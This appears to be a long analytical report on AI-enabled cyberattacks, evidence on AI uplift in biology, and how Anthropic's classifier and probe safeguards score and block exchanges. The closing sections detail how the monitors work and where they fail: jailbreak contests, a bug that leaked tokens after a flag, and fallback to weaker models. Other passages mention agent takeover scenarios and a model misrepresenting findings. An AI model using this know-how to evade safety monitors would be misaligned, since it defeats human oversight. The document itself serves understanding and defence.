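The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It said attackers had used AI against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of a Trump administration executive order.

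The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. Its evidence comes from its own investigations and from reports by victims and others. Some of it is fairly direct, because ARTEX can leave its name in a victim's records. Other signs, such as very fast activity, are less certain, since conventional software can also work quickly.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. As The Hacker News points out, CISA didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA agreed with the NCSC that the tools let attackers use the same techniques faster and against more organisations. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI was unlikely to change attackers'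 goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Japan's surge in reported breaches

Japan has the most detailed numbers, but they contain the least information about AI. Businesses there have to report certain leaks of personal data to a national regulator. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access:

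| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports with more than 1 million people affected | Reports with an unknown number affected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 |

In the first 16 days of October, the regulator received about 52 reports a day, compared with five or six a day in April. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the total for the whole previous fiscal year at 1,256, so the regulator received about two-thirds of a normal year's reports in those 16 days. The 260 million in the title is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

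Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. But the regulator's table doesn't record whether the attackers used AI, and it counts reports rather than attacks. When a company outsources its data handling, it and the contractor may both report the same leak, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients could produce many reports. This may have affected the 2026 count a great deal, since Nippon.com also reported a surge in breaches through contractors that year in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

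The timing gives some support to the idea that AI contributed. The jump in October came soon after attackers adopted ARTEX, and the NCSC also saw a rise from September. But Japanese reports had been growing every month since May, before ARTEX came out. The figures are strong evidence of a surge in reported breaches, but only weak evidence that AI caused it. To separate the causes, investigators would need to record how each attacker got in, whether they used an AI tool, and which reports describe the same incident.

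### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have also used AI to find many flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

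More flaws can mean more exploited flaws even if attackers use only a small, steady share of them. If attackers exploited 1% of flaws, an increase from 10,000 flaws to 20,000 would raise the number exploited from 100 to 200. Attackers may also need time to exploit the newest flaws, so exploitation could rise later. Horne himself warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months.

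Flaw counts also leave out much of what happened in the autumn. An attacker who finds a forgotten key or a badly configured system doesn't need a newly discovered software flaw. Attacks can therefore rise sharply even when attackers exploit only a small share of new flaws.

The larger problem for defenders is fixing the flaws that AI finds. Horne said AI was helping people fix flaws faster as well as find them, but maintainers still have to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. If people find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, known flaws will pile up.

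Attackers may not know about a flaw that is awaiting repair, but an attacker with a similar model could find it independently. Publishing the repair also helps attackers see what was wrong, and models are already good at turning known flaws into exploits, so users who delay installing the update may be in more danger than before. AI-driven discovery helps defenders only if maintainers and users can finish the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws.

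### How long do defenders have?

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The signatories know the models well, but some also sell AI to the companies at risk and to those defending them.

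The warning makes sense if defenders have a temporary head start with the strongest models, and some evidence suggests they do. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models through August, and attackers used its less capable models instead. Open-weight models were also still some months behind the best closed ones. The NCSC found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses in the autumn, which suggests they either couldn't yet find new flaws in well-protected products or didn't need to.

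Poorly defended organisations, however, had already run out of time. Criminals were using AI agents successfully before the letter came out, and the FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changed the risk for all organisations.

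*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes interviews with security experts who think established controls can manage most of the danger. Much of their argument concerns AI agents that escape their developers' control, rather than criminals using AI. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that the most capable models can't copy themselves across the internet because they need extremely expensive computers. That limit gives companies little protection from attackers who have access to a model in somebody else's data centre.

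Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Martin objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would work, persist or escape law enforcement. The known attacks support his scepticism, because people still chose the targets, most targets in the CrowdStrike case weren't infected with malware, and the tools were easy to detect.

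The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which is the best evidence for relying on established controls. But many organisations had neglected that practice for years, and AI makes their neglect more dangerous. A security team that reviews alerts the next morning also can't stop an intruder who gains privileged access in three hours. The FBI therefore recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen login details and isolate affected computers, and that people review these actions afterwards.

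Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The longer term is less clear. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where human input still matters, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. That would favour well-resourced states over ordinary criminals, but only against organisations that had already fixed the flaws AI can find.

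## How much do AI models help with dangerous biology?

AI models can greatly help people with little scientific training solve biology problems on a computer. There is much less evidence that they help such people succeed in a laboratory. The largest public trial found no significant difference in how many novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks with and without AI, but it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

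Investigators can study real cyberattacks, but most of the evidence on biology comes from trials and tests, each of which covers only part of the work an attacker would have to do.

### Knowledge and hands-on skill

The main reason to expect uplift is that a model can give a beginner help that once required an expert. It can answer specialised questions, suggest why an experiment failed and turn a general aim into a plan. It can also operate design tools, which are AI models trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a project in which researchers used such tools to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. But the paper reports that no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in a laboratory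 that it works.

The usual counterargument is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that are hard to write down and have to be learned through practice. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, and often colleagues with other skills. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a lone attacker to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group could turn the same information into practical capacity.

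In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as an obstacle because they lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. They contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

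Much of the disagreement depends on that last claim. If it is right, a lack of laboratory experience might delay an attacker by only weeks or months. If the attacker would also have to diagnose unfamiliar failures, the delay could be years, unless a model could supply the missing judgement. The SecureBio scientists based the estimates on their own experience, not on an experiment. They point out that many students and some amateurs have learned basic laboratory skills, but students usually have teachers and working equipment, which someone working in secret might lack.

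Automation could also reduce the manual skill an attacker needs, though the attacker would have to get access to expensive equipment. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot assembled DNA correctly using scripts written by an OpenAI model. Another robotic system grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Trials with novices provide little evidence about how much a model helps such scientists.

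### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of hands-on work, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

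The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

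The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which together represent the core of making a virus in a laboratory. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit reasonably well with any effect from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

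None of the separate tasks showed a significant difference in the full group either, although success rates were higher with models in four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% with models and 62.5% without. That result deserves some caution, because excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias, and comparing several outcomes makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

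Participants with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI raises the success rate at all at 85.5%, and an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Pooling the tasks makes better use of scarce data, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

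### What the null result can exclude

A null result, or failure to find a clear difference, can mean that no important difference exists or that the trial was too small to detect one. This trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected.

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a ratio of about 2.1. Expert forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the trial's confidence interval, so the relative effect could still be as large as expected. But the result rules out a success rate near 40% for novices using those models in those conditions.

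Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, from about 6.6% to 12% of participants, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The laboratory conditions were also easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. But participants couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

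The trial offers evidence for both sides of the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. This supports the view that beginners can pick up basic skills in weeks. But more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the core tasks.

### Poor advice or poor technique?

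The participants often got wrong advice from the models, which held them back in addition to their lack of hands-on skill. SecureBio and the research institute RAND found this by examining the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

Rodriguez and colleagues focused on a computer-only planning step in the DNA task. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of these completed the task.

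The recount makes the laboratory work look easier, because it raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56 people) to 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure may overstate how well the people who planned badly would have done in the laboratory, since those who planned well may also have been more careful there. The recount also covers only the group with models, so it doesn't show that models helped more than the original comparison suggested.

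Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. It would still need human participants, because a novice can misunderstand good advice or carry it out badly.

Other findings from the trial suggest that participants didn't work very well with the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. In the group with models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and participants' belief that the models had helped them declined between the second and eighth weeks.

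### Trials on a computer

The effect is much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some of the problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

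Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts could look things up, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI or ask colleagues. The comparison shows that a novice with a model can produce better answers than an expert working quickly, but it doesn't show that the novice has become an expert.

The design has other weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific or technical background, worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, each sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually completed one coding task each. Some participants found a few of the public test questions and their answers online. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they probably don't account for a fourfold difference.

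Earlier computer-based trials had found little benefit from AI models. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over using the internet alone. They also cite a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without models.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Effect of access to models |
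|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 people | Questions about creating biological threats | At most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy |
| RAND | Red teams | Written attack plans | No significant difference in viability |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 0.79 times the success rate on the core tasks (0.24–2.62) |

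Better models may explain why Zhang and colleagues found more uplift than OpenAI and RAND had. But better models can't easily explain the gap between the two most recent trials, because both used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That gap probably comes from the tasks and how the researchers scored them.

An accuracy score rises whenever a model helps with another question, but the completion rate for a sequence of tasks can stay low if one step remains very hard. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of success at each of two steps and a 10% chance at a third. The chance of completing all three is 3.6%. If a model raises the first two chances to 80% but doesn't help with the third, the chance of completing all three rises only to 6.4%. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss that change, even though the model had helped a lot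 with two of the three steps.

Companies also run their own trials with people before releasing a model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants, so one unusually able person could change the result.

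### Tests of models alone

Testing a model without a human user is faster and cheaper, so developers can repeat the test with each new release. One of the best-known examples is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones to score, which is one reason even experts score low.

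Chan and colleagues report that virologists got 22.1% of the test questions in their own areas right, while the best model in the original study got 43.8%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the test, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5, both older models. Those two ranked in the opposite order on the previous version, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of which model could do more harm.

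Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on tests that use unpublished data, so that models could not rely on memorised answers. One test concerns the shells of the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The models received 1,000 altered versions of a shell and had to estimate the probability that each would assemble correctly.

Anthropic scored these estimates by the chance that a model ranked a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Using only its general knowledge and reasoning, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised AI model trained on proteins. It also outscored every other model that Anthropic tested under that condition. Anthropic did not compare the models with humans, and a specialist might have got better results from ESM-2 by using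 it in a more sophisticated way.

Dyno's other test does have a human comparison. People and models are given RNA sequences with measurements, but aren't told what the measurements mean. They have to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new sequences that score well. Dyno has given the task to 57 of the leading US specialists in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of these specialists at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best specialist.

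These scores are good evidence that a model can do difficult computational work on data it has never seen, but weaker evidence that it would help someone build a weapon. A virus needs many other properties besides a working shell, and Anthropic treats success on each test as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model can design new biological sequences.

A high score also does not show that a user will get the benefit. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or which details matter. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on biology tests, including the virology test, but those models made no significant difference to completion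 of the core laboratory tasks.

Tests without human participants also show a gap between answering questions and completing a project. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), AISI found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to carry out a DNA design task from start to finish.

OpenAI has begun to test models on more than answering questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests. In one, a model has to predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. In another, it has to invent new computational methods. In the third, an outside company measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out. These tests come closer to measuring scientific judgement than multiple-choice questions do, but a simulation leaves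 out the physical mistakes that may defeat a novice.

### Current judgements of the strongest models

Anthropic relies heavily on experts' opinions to decide whether a model has crossed its biological thresholds. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the level for significant help with known weapons. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed for new weapons.

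The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on Anthropic's uplift scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. Two of the three chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With so few reviewers, one person's way of using the model can greatly affect the results.

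Anthropic also took part in a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher on average than the other three. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

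This suggests that a model can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. It doesn't measure uplift, because no team worked without the model. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without it, but people sometimes misjudge what they could have done by other means.

The weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 mostly concern judgement. It rarely came up with new ideas and tended to produce the same design however people prompted it. It also wrote overly optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Users who knew the field often caught these errors, but other users carried them forward. The same weaknesses could limit the help that a novice gets with a known weapon, even though Anthropic's CB-2 decision concerns well-resourced teams working on new weapons.

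Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a new exercise in which teams again had 16 hours. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with the earlier Opus 5.5.

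Those figures suggest large time savings on research and planning, but none of the plans scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new or which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz, an independent commentator on AI, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. But he doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump before it happened, and he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its decision. His doubt is reasonable, because the decision depends partly on weaknesses that users might learn to work around. Anthropic says that better prompts and supporting software already reduce some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although the lack of new ideas remains. If someone found a way around the rest after release, the same model could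 become more useful to an attacker.

The small number of experts and the lack of a clear numerical cut-off for CB-2 both make a jump in capability harder to spot. Anthropic places neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 at CB-2, but it has partly allowed for a mistake by giving both models broader biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5.

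## How does a classifier safeguard work?

Those broader biological safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, which score a conversation as it happens and stop it if the score gets too high. They have to check every conversation, and nearly all are harmless, so even a little computing power per conversation or a low error rate adds up quickly. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers to resist attacks better while using far less computing power.

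### From request to answer

In the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from 2025, an input classifier reads the user's request and gives it a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that it is harmful. If the score is above a threshold set by Anthropic, the exchange ends before the main model starts its answer. Otherwise the main model begins to write, and an output classifier starts scoring what it writes.

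Anthropic trained the output classifier to give a new score after every token, so that the system can check an answer without holding it all back. Chatbots show text as they produce it, and users would notice the delay if they had to wait for the full answer to be checked. Each score estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, based on the text so far. When a score crosses the threshold, the system stops sending text to the user.

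In training, each example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the complete answer. The training penalises the classifier at every token where its running estimate differs from that label. Anthropic got better results by using the highest score so far as the running estimate:

p_t = max(σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(z_t))

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Taking the maximum matches how the system works, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

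The software around the classifier also has to act on a flag immediately. In Anthropic's first jailbreak contest, which had ten forbidden questions, the classifier flagged the model's answers to one participant, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. This made it look as if the participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Choosing the threshold

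A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful exchanges are rare, even an accurate classifier may flag more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will produce about 100 false positives for every harmful exchange.

Developers can start by deciding how many false positives they will accept. For most of its 2026 comparisons, Anthropic set each classifier to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. This makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more conversations.

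Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose their threshold differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false positives, giving the most weight to false positives on requests unrelated to hacking. They chose the threshold on one set of examples and tested it on another, because a threshold tested on the same examples used to choose it might perform better than it would on new ones.

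### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. Anthropic's Fable models usually fall back to a weaker model instead, and the user sees a message saying so, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* explains that software developers who use Anthropic's programming interface receive a blocked response unless they build the fallback themselves.

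The replacement model depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) described a system that sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A month later, Anthropic was sending flagged cyber requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that the replacement has to be weak in the area the classifier protects. Opus 5 is much weaker than Fable in biology, but with its safeguards off it turned more than half of the Firefox crashes into full exploits.

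Falling back to a weaker model makes a low threshold easier to tolerate, but an attacker whose request the classifier correctly flags can still try to get help from the weaker model. The protection therefore depends partly on how limited that model's knowledge is and on its own safeguards.

### Turning written rules into training data

Training a classifier requires many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Anthropic generates most of them from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

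Anthropic gives the constitution to a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. This model writes requests in every category and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any refusals, since a refusal labeled "harmful" would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

Software then varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks through automated red-teaming. This variety helps the classifier recognise harmful content however someone words it. To reduce false positives, Anthropic also adds harmless requests written by contractors.

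Anthropic uses these examples to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing to train an existing model on the new task. It first tried giving an ordinary model a prompt that described the rules. Fine-tuning let Anthropic correct specific weaknesses that red-teaming had found, and use a smaller model that cost less to run.

The main advantage of a constitution is that the developer can change the rules without collecting a new set of real conversations. The developer can edit the text, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic did this for biology in the summer of 2026. Fable 5's first biology classifier deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic describes these probably harmless requests as a safety margin, because blocking them reduces the chance of missing a similar request that is harmful.

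Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. Raising the threshold instead would have let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. Better examples can help a classifier distinguish between similar requests, so that it needs a smaller safety margin to catch the same harmful ones.

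Synthetic examples, however, may miss some of the ways real users phrase things, because they reflect what the people who wrote the constitution thought to include and what the model generated from it. Anthropic suggests that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Reading the request and answer together

In Anthropic's 2025 design, neither classifier received both the request and the answer. As a result, the output classifier could misclassify an answer because it lacked the request, and the input classifier could miss a request whose harmful meaning became clear only when the main model started to answer.

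In 2026, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, as an input classifier would. While the main model answers, the classifier scores the output in small batches of tokens, together with the request. The system stores its calculations for the earlier text so that it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

Anthropic's existing input classifiers worked well when given the model's answer as well as the user's request, so the company didn't need a new training method. In red-teaming, adding the answer cut the rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt by about half.

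But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced. In the older design, a very small model read the answers, and a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, read only the requests. Now the larger model had to read both. Anthropic could have kept a separate output classifier as an extra layer, but chose the simpler design.

### How a cascade saves computing power

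Most exchanges are so obviously harmless that they don't need an expensive classifier. Anthropic therefore built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Let the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic be 1. If the first classifier costs a third as much and passes on 10% of traffic, the total cost is:

0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

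The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the second classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that cost (0.33 ÷ 0.43), even though its classifier is cheaper, because it reads ten times as many exchanges as the second stage.

The first classifier can have many false positives, since a flag only leads to a second check. Anthropic set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that its own red-teamers had produced, because the second classifier only checks what the first one flags. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. A lower threshold at the second stage can make up for some of this loss, and is practical because far fewer harmless exchanges reach it.

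The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. But a newer, more efficient second classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The calculation above gives a factor of 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.43), so it only approximates the real system.

The next saving had to come from the first classifier. Halving its compute would reduce the total from 0.43 to about 0.27, whereas halving the second classifier's would reduce it only to 0.38. Anthropic went further and replaced the first classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

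### How a probe works

The main model has to calculate its activations, layer by layer, in order to write its answer, so a probe can reuse them instead of processing the text again. Anthropic's probe estimates the probability of harm with one simple formula:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

In this formula, ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability. Training finds values of W and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

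A probe needs very little computation by the standards of language models. Anthropic estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's own probe also reads every layer of the model it monitors, because versions that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

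The basic formula has two problems when the system has to make a new decision at every token. One is that a single misleading token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. Anthropic fixes this by averaging the raw scores z = Wᵀψ + b over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Anthropic averaged scores over a window of 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a raw score of −2 and one has a score of 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is about −1.4, which gives a probability of only about 20%. A harmful passage usually produces high scores for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average.

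In deployment, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average. This works in a similar way, but the system stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The other problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations can have the same harmless opening even if only one later becomes harmful. During that opening, the probe receives identical activations, but the label is "harmful" for one conversation and "harmless" for the other. Ordinary training would push it towards a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. In use, that could lead it to flag many innocent conversations.

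Anthropic therefore gives more weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. The weight on token t is:

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄_s/τ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the scored tokens in the exchange, so the weights add to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. If three tokens have average scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high.

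The same weighting discourages false positives. If the probe gives a high score to any part of a harmless exchange, that part gets most of the weight and therefore a large penalty. This suits a system in which one wrong flag cuts off everything that follows. Anthropic tested the averaging and the weighting separately. Each reduced the number of successful attacks, but the two together worked best.

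### Combining the probe and the classifier

By itself, the probe missed almost as few attacks as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it was better suited to passing exchanges on than to blocking them. Anthropic's final design runs the probe on everything and sends an exchange to the Haiku-based classifier only when the probe's score crosses a threshold. The final score combines both:

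z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives a raw score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, which converts to a probability of about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the answer would continue even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the two systems tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on red-teaming attempts agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers. Combining systems helps more when they fail on different exchanges, because each can correct the other. The combination did better than either system alone and than a pair of ordinary classifiers that took more compute to run.

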